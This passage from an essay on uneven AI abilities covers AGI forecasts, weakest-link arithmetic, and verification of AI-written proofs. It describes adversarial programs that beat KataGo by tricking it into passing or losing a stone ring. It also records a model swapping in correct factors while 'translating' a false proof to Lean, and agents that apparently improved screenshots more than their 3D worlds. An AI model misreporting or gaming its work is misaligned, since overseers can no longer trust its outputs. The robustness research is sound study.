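The remaining weaknesses seem to lie more in long projects and in work that is hard to grade. Mollick writes that the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 on most tests but not on GDPval-AA or AA-Briefcase, where a judge assesses finished work. Fable 5.2 scored only 7.2 percent on a benchmark of legal work. It also did poorly at running a simulated vending-machine business, where it paid 40 percent more for stock and had trouble with memory.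 That result is hard to interpret because the model treated suppliers and customers as possible traps and took few financial risks.

However, some evidence suggests that long projects may be the next weakness to disappear. Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which Mowshowitz considers important enough to show that the model can handle previously impossible tasks. Alternatively, long projects may look like the main weakness because models have only recently become good enough to be given them.

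Mollick's trials suggest a more specific weakness in detecting its own problems. Fable 5.2 could fix a dull website when he complained, and its output of three-dimensional worlds recovered to more than 30 a day after he ordered a review of the rules, but it hadn't detected either problem before he stepped in. Burnell and colleagues would classify much of this ability as metacognition, an area where they found too few good tests. A model could therefore improve on nearly every available benchmark and still be worse than an average adult at detecting when its work has gone wrong.

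## What the answer changes in forecasts of timing

If a machine's abilities are uneven, it reaches "human level at everything" only when its last skill reaches the human average. By then, its stronger skills may have had large effects for years.

The dates can be far apart, as with the hypothetical machine whose five skills reach the human average in 2030, 2033, 2036, 2039 and 2042. If each skill improves by half a standard deviation a year, it takes four years to go from average to two standard deviations above average.

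| What an effect requires | Year it becomes possible |
|---|---|
| First skill at +2 | 2034 |
| First two skills at +2 | 2037 |
| All five skills at the human average | 2042 |
| All five skills at +2 | 2046 |

Someone who prepared for human-level AI to arrive in 2042 would be eight years late for an effect that needs only the first skill, and four years early for one that needs all five skills at a high level.

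### Effects that need only a few skills

An AI's lack of an ability is reassuring only if causing the feared harm requires that ability. AlphaStar could beat nearly every StarCraft player without understanding English or having emotions, because winning requires neither. An AI might not need them to break into a bank's computers either. Real conflicts lack StarCraft's fixed rules, though, so abilities that are useless in the game could matter outside it.

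A machine may also manage without a skill that people use for the same task. The first chess programs to beat the world champion won by searching far more moves than a person could, although the best grandmasters probably still had better intuition about positions. So a list of the skills people use in a job is an unreliable guide to what a machine needs to do it.

The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio applied this reasoning to dangerous capabilities at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio said people can give up the idea of an "AGI moment" if abilities stay uneven. He wanted scientists to evaluate specific capabilities and risks instead, and said "we could well be in a world where AI already has these dangerous capabilities". The International AI Safety Report, which he was launching, describes a competition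 in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Unevenness alone doesn't make dangerous abilities arrive early, because they could be among a machine's weakest. Bengio's warning is convincing because computer security and written persuasion are among the strengths of current systems, and neither requires handling objects.

AI could also reach "human level" before it has large effects, since one more researcher of ordinary ability would hardly speed up science. If AI transforms research soon after reaching human level, the cause will probably be advantages it already had, such as its breadth of knowledge or the low cost of running thousands of copies. For some questions, such as whether an AI deserves moral consideration, human level may be irrelevant. Most people think animals deserve such consideration, so an AI may not need to match people at anything to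 deserve it.

### Work that needs every step

Unevenness has the opposite effect on work in which every step must succeed, because the weakest skill then sets the date. Suppose a job has ten steps. A machine succeeds 99 percent of the time at nine of them and 50 percent of the time at the tenth. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects mistakes, its chance of finishing the job is

$$0.99^9 \times 0.50 \approx 0.46$$

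The machine's average success rate per step is 94 percent, yet it fails at the job more often than it succeeds. Perfecting the nine good steps would raise its chance of finishing the job only to 50 percent, while raising the weak step to 99 percent would bring that chance to 90 percent.

The machine can get around a weak step by trying again if it can recognise a success and a failed attempt does no harm. Five independent attempts would raise its success at the weak step to 97 percent and at the whole job to 88 percent. Retrying works for writing a computer program that has a good set of tests, but not for making a surgical incision.

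A person can also take over the step that the AI does badly. If that step used to take a tenth of the working time and the AI does the rest instantly, the job becomes ten times faster, which is the most that speeding up the other steps can achieve. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. An employer can't do without people until the AI's weakest skill is good enough, but AI can save a great deal of time before then.

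Self-driving cars show that a system may handle 90 or even 99 percent of cases long before anyone can trust it without supervision, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed out in *The shape of AGI* when GPT-4 was new. A car that managed 99 percent of trips would fail someone who commutes five days a week about once every ten weeks. Barak expected a similar delay in other work, perhaps of a decade or two, between showing that AI can do 90 percent of a job's tasks and using it widely in that job.

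He cited the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, of which automation seems to have eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Translation software had also been available for years without eliminating translators, though many had moved to checking a machine's first draft. But these precedents may be misleading, because earlier machines could not learn to do the rest of a job and a general system might.

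Weak links are especially harmful when an opponent can look for them. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat one of the strongest Go programs by using a strategy it couldn't recognise, although it would have beaten him easily in a normal game. An attacker who uses an uneven AI can often choose a target that suits its strengths, while a defender has to protect every target. This is a reason to expect some harmful uses of such an AI before it can replace the people who guard against them.

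### Why the average rises slowly

Barak also used the variety of skills to argue that overall progress will be gradual. A single ability often follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for a while, rising quickly and then levelling off. A job requires many abilities, and their curves rise at different times. When Barak averaged five such curves, drawn at random, the average rose much more gradually.

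Suppose each of the five skills in the earlier timetable follows an S-curve that rises from 10 to 90 percent success in two years and passes 50 percent in the year the timetable gives for it. Their average success rate then takes twelve years to make the same rise, from 2030 to 2042.

If all five curves rose together, the average would rise as steeply as each one. That could happen in what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, where one underlying ability supports many tasks, if the tasks also become feasible at about the same level of that ability.

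The averaging argument also fails when a job needs every skill at once. Success then depends on the product of the five curves, which stays close to zero until the last curve rises, then goes from about 10 percent in 2041 to about 90 percent in 2043. Someone tracking the average would see steady progress for twelve years, while someone counting finished jobs would see almost none for eleven years and then a sudden jump. Forecasters who say "AI will progress gradually" therefore need to specify whether they mean average skill or completed work.

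Barak also assumed a time scale, expecting the computing power available for a given budget to grow about tenfold every five to ten years. He thought AI's contribution to AI research would speed up this growth without changing the shape of progress. If AI greatly speeds up research, even widely separated curves could pass within a short time.

### A narrow skill that moves the forecast

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, builds its predictions around such narrow abilities. One of its milestones is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. An AI could reach this milestone and still be very bad at cooking or comforting a child.

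Besides programming, AI research requires "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running, and many people have expected AI to remain weak at it. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this judgement, using a "compute multiplier" that expresses good choices of experiment as extra computing power. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat the expert baseline by a factor of 2.30. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. The best multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025.

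When the researchers put their results into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. The model's probability that better research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. These figures depend on the test reflecting research at leading companies and on the trend continuing. The researchers call the substitution naive, and they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers, which favours AI. But Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts and might have done better with an equal budget.

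A single ability had moved the forecast by more than a year and a half, with no assumption that AI had reached the human average at everything else. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### How wording moves the date

By some definitions, AGI already exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that it had arrived. They were judging generality alone, and language models could already do many things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data, so by his standard even the models of September 2026 don't qualify.

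Wording can matter just as much within a single survey. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls "high-level machine intelligence", and also when all occupations will be fully automatable. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. But in the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave the first a 50 percent chance by 2047 and the second a 50 percent chance only by 2116.

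The contradiction persisted in the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the dates were 2042 and 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines can do everything better. But the survey asked which jobs machines could do, not which ones people would keep. 80,000 Hours also suggests that respondents may not think carefully about the questions.

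Even specialists mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap as an effect of wording, but describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human. That definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's older survey and sets a much lower standard.

The way people have to express their answers can also affect their estimates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) says that changing the wording of one of the institute's surveys on existential risk altered the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000. That result involved tiny probabilities, which people find particularly hard to judge, so few questions about AI dates are likely to be as sensitive.

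### Four milestones compared

Metaculus has two popular questions about general AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has the easier criteria. A single system must hold a convincing conversation, interpret ambiguous sentences, reach the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the term AGI for such a system, without the word "weakly".

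The bar sets a minimum for every item on a very short list, so one awkward item can determine the date. In a related prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against success because of the video game and the requirement that a single system do everything. Between October 2025 and July 2026, a period of rapid progress in AI, the Metaculus median moved ten months later, from October 2027 to August 2028. Forecasters may have concluded that meeting the remaining conditions, or showing that one system met them all, would take longer than they had thought.

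The second question concerns the "first general AI system". To qualify, a system must solve programming problems, assemble a complicated model car by controlling a robot, and pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to expose it as an AI. It must also average 90 percent on a large set of academic subjects and score at least 75 percent in each. Assembling the car may well determine the date, since AI is still weak at handling objects. The median forecast was September 2032 in Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026, and October 2032 by July.

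*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets the most detailed bar. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as a person and still qualify. But a footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a higher standard.

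| Milestone | Bar in brief | Median | Who answered, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 | About 1,800 Metaculus users, to July 2026 |
| First general AI system | One system passes harder tests, including robot assembly | October 2032 | About 1,900 Metaculus users, to July 2026 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | AI researchers, December 2024 |
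| Institute's AGI | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Expert panel, April to May 2026 |

*Latest median dates found for four milestones; the last assumes that AGI arrives before 2100*

The institute's date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which experts gave an 80 percent chance. If that happens, they gave a 50 percent chance that it will be by 2050 and a 75 percent chance that it will be by 2065. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of 40 percent by 2050, rising to 50 percent in about 2057. This calculation is rough because each figure is a median of many people's answers. Superforecasters on the panel gave 2047 instead of 2050.

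The differences between the dates reflect more than how hard the milestones are. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows a system to fail one task in ten, yet its date is later. This may be partly because "human workers" in the first definition could mean ordinary ones, whereas the institute specifies very good ones. The institute's panellists also have to predict when most of them will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

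The forecasters also differ. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer and can update their forecasts at any time. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and only 10 percent responded. Portfolio reports that its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The survey responses also predate nearly two years of progress.

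Two crowds can forecast different dates even when the criteria are identical. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the second Metaculus question and gave an expected date of 2036. Some of the difference may arise because an expected date is an average, and a few forecasts near 2100 can make the average later without changing the median.

### Naming the ability

The institute's panel also forecast a much more specific ability, completing long software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, with length counted in hours of expert human work. The median superforecaster expected a model to succeed at 80 percent of eight-hour tasks by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030, twenty years before the experts' forecast for AGI, although the panel answered both questions in the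 same few weeks.

Forecasters can soon find out whether a forecast of this kind was wrong. The experts expected the 80 percent record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. A forecaster who had expected slow progress would have learned of the mistake within weeks. Someone who predicts AGI for 2050 may wait decades to check the prediction, and then find that people disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

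Even a forecast that names a specific ability has to connect that ability to an effect. If a project consisted of five eight-hour tasks and a model had an independent 80 percent chance of completing each one, it would finish the whole project about a third of the time, unless someone corrected its mistakes. An employer who wants to know when AI can take over such projects needs a forecast of when it will be able to complete longer tasks, or of how well it will detect its own errors.

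Forecasts also need a carefully chosen reference group. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* argues against saying that an AI has not reached human level because the best players of a game still beat it, since no human would meet a standard of being the best at everything. The institute compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, which keeps the standard from rising over time.

Forecasters can then ask which skills an effect requires, and at what level. A question that combines several achievements hides these requirements. The institute has used a "rapid progress" scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. If each achievement independently had a 50 percent chance of happening by some date, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. If one underlying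 ability produced all of them together, the chance would be 50 percent. A low forecast for the scenario could therefore come from someone who doubts all four achievements or someone who doubts only the novels.

Fraud by text message is a simpler case. It requires persuasive writing, a story that stays consistent for weeks and a way to collect the money. AI is already good at persuasive writing, and a criminal can provide the way to collect the money. The date when AI makes such fraud much more common therefore depends mainly on its memory and the cost of running it, and hardly at all on when it can do physical tasks such as preparing food.

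## What the answer changes in forecasts of behaviour

People constantly predict one another's behaviour from small samples. Someone who hears a new colleague explain a tax rule well will assume that she can also add up a column of figures and that she will remember the conversation tomorrow. Such guesses are usually right because human abilities are correlated. If two mental tests correlate at 0.5, roughly the typical figure, somebody who scores two standard deviations above average on one has about an 88 percent chance of scoring above average on the other.

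Psychologists measured the correlation between abilities in people, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a machine that is good at one task is to be good at another. A machine with uneven abilities can explain tax rules better than most accountants and remember nothing the next day. Correlations between language models' scores don't provide that estimate either, because they leave out weaknesses that all the models share.

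### An exam and the job it certifies for

Professional exams rely on the same inference. A bar exam tests legal knowledge and reasoning, and those who pass may represent clients. It doesn't test whether candidates can remember a client from one week to the next, because nearly every adult who can pass the exam can also do that. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but two years later *A Definition of AGI* still gave GPT-5 no points for storing new memories. The exam result would have misled a law firm about the model mainly because the exam leaves out abilities that nearly all human candidates have.

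Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. They showed participants a benchmark question and asked how likely a model was to answer it correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

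For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. The changes people did make were consistent enough for a small language model to predict. Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to assess how well different models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little, but worse when mistakes mattered a lot. People became overconfident about the largest models after seeing a few answers, so a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions they gave it.

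Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how a more capable model can give its users more wrong answers. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who correctly judges the first model will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may assume that it can also solve single-variable ones. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

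The study comes close to comparing benchmark scores with performance in use, but it modelled people's choices among benchmark questions and didn't observe anyone at work. The models are also old, and people who use a model every day can learn about weaknesses that a single answer wouldn't reveal. Newer models could still cause the same problem, because people tend to give a more impressive model harder and more important work.

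### Predicting a stronger player

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses chess to explain what people can predict about a system that is better than they are. An amateur facing the world champion can't reliably predict the champion's moves, because anyone who could would play just as well as the champion. But the amateur can be very confident that the champion will win.

In domains where a machine is superhuman, its results are easier to predict than its methods. In the experiments on written persuasion, for example, someone might have predicted that the AI would change more minds than champion debaters, but not how many checkable claims it would make.

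Predicting the result requires knowing the machine's goal, which is easy in chess because the rules define winning. It was harder with the agents that Ethan Mollick told to improve their three-dimensional worlds. Predicting that their screenshots would improve would have been safer than predicting that the worlds themselves would.

The size of the machine's lead also matters. If a machine is "efficient" in Yudkowsky's sense, human advice no longer improves its choices, so people should expect it to notice any opportunity they can see. The owners of a computer network should assume that an efficient attacking AI will find every weakness they know about. An AI that is only better than humans on average may miss a weakness that is obvious to the owners.

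Ordinary human expectations can lead the same person to expect too little of a machine in its best domains and too much in its worst. Someone who had just watched an AI solve Olympiad problems, for example, would expect it to know that a car has to be driven to the repair shop, which it may not.

The second mistake should be less common with a machine that meets the floor reading, but a machine can be superhuman on average in a domain and still be terrible at a few kinds of problem within it.

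### The Go program that loses to a simple trick

KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go by playing against itself and plays much better than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. This program started with random moves and trained against stronger and stronger versions of KataGo, which didn't learn from the games. It could also check how KataGo's network would respond to any position.

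A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the opponent first learned to win by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer rules in use. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the opponent took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the opponent lost all of the next 1,000 games.

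Wang and colleagues trained a new opponent against the protected version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new opponent won 97 percent of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Even at ten million steps per move, KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games.

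The opponent loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so these players can't be ranked in a single order of strength.

People can copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the opponent's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several more leading Go programs.

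In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08 percent of its practice games. By May 2023, the original opponent couldn't win any of 50 games against the latest version. After more training, the opponent won 47 percent of 400 games, even though KataGo was searching further ahead than in the earlier 50.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair. The first was the training on ring positions that KataGo's developers had continued to give it. In the second, KataGo and an opponent took turns improving for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program with a different type of neural network.

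| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games lost to the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after practice with rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different network | 65,536 | 78% |

*How often Go programs lost to opponents trained to exploit them*

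The repairs helped, and they made successful attacks harder to develop. Part of the decline in the table comes from the extra search, which makes a program harder to beat. But no repair made the programs safe from new opponents, although Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can easily learn to defend against the ring strategy. One new opponent, which didn't need rings, got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91 percent of its games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move.

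Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself, because it then rarely encounters strategies it wouldn't use itself. The small model trained on the 15 puzzle failed on nearly solved boards for a similar reason.

The prediction that KataGo will win is excellent against a professional playing normally but poor against an opponent who knows the ring strategy. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their study. They accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates don't show how easily other superhuman systems would fail.

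### What one error or one high score shows

Some critics take strange failures as evidence that AI's abilities are superficial. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues studied programs that misidentify pictures after changes too small for people to notice. They compared these programs to a "Potemkin village", which looks real until someone steps off the usual route. Gary Marcus has used similar cases to argue that these systems haven't learned the concepts people credit them with.

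In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this argument assumes a single scale of intelligence, which they reject. On such a scale, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would put a machine well below any human. If no such scale exists, the mistake shows only that the machine has a blind spot. People have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, but nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

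Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that image programs respond consistently to features of the altered pictures that people can't see, so the programs' answers aren't random even though they are wrong by human standards.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to successes, such as a high score on an IQ test. A single result, brilliant or absurd, is weak evidence of a machine's overall level. It is better evidence of how the machine will do on similar problems, so KataGo's first loss to the ring strategy was a good reason to test it on other rings.

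Critics can answer that strange errors still matter wherever people need reliable machines. Wang and colleagues write that failures in Go are entertaining, but similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could be disastrous. A car that drives better than people on average is still dangerous if it can't recognise one kind of junction.

Copying makes such weaknesses worse. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but every copy of a program has the same blind spot, so somebody who discovers it can exploit them all. A machine can therefore have outstanding general ability, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, and still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised.

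Measuring typical performance and finding rare failures require different methods. If a machine handles 300 randomly chosen cases without a failure, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than one case in 100. To show with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 cases without a failure. But these figures apply only to the kinds of case in the sample, and large rings hardly ever come up in ordinary games of Go. To find such a weakness, testers have to search for it deliberately, and search again after each repair.

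An employer who wants to predict how a machine will do a job should also test parts of the job that nobody would think to test in a human applicant, such as remembering yesterday's instructions.

### Checking work that exceeds the checker

If people can't follow a machine's methods, they need another way to check its results. In Go they can count the score, but in mathematics they have to decide whether a proof is correct, which may be hard even for experts.

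On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, written largely by a model it had not released. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

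This sign error shows how one mistake can spread when manuscripts build on one another. It doesn't show that the model is bad at mathematics, since students often make sign errors too. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 groups of results from the release, identifies other results that depend on unverified manuscripts and lists several famous problems whose claimed solutions still need independent checking.

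About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Checking a step is much easier than discovering it, so a simple program can verify work that no person could have produced. Mathematicians have to check the remaining results by reading the manuscripts.

By late November, they were far from finished. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about proofs without a Lean version.

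Even a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written one is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple true statement:

$$x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0\quad\text{whenever }x\ge -1$$

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a false proof claiming that the left side equals $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This is false, because at $x=0$ the left side is 1 and the product is −1. When told to translate the argument into Lean, Astra used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof. Lean had verified the statement, but not the argument Astra was supposed to translate.

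Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, which OpenAI had published in September. At one step, the written proof claims a stronger bound than the Lean version establishes. They say the Lean check can't confirm the written proof, but they don't claim the proof is wrong.

The theorem itself is probably correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians want to learn from the written argument and reuse parts of it, so they still have to check it themselves. They also have to judge whether a result is new and important, which Lean can't do.

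The usual signs of a good paper may not help editors. Human mathematicians who write incomprehensibly often turn out to be confused, so an editor can reasonably use the quality of the writing to guess the quality of the proof. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

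These would be good reasons to expect a bad proof from a human author, but an AI with uneven abilities may just be much better at proving theorems than at explaining them. The Monash mathematician also consulted GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled at least one prominent result a serious hallucination. That doesn't establish that the result is wrong, because an older model may be no better than a person at following the proof.

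The release also gives little indication of how the model would do on a new problem. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published only the results the company considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Mathematicians could then see which kinds of problem it usually solves.

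OpenAI announced more results on 26 October and chose different ways to have them checked. It published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a claim about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems, along with a Lean version of the disproof. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the experts examining it include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, and that they don't want their involvement to count as certification.

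OpenAI has an unpublished 1,147-page proof of another result, on the existence of the Yang-Mills theories used in particle physics. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it, and until then nobody else can check it.
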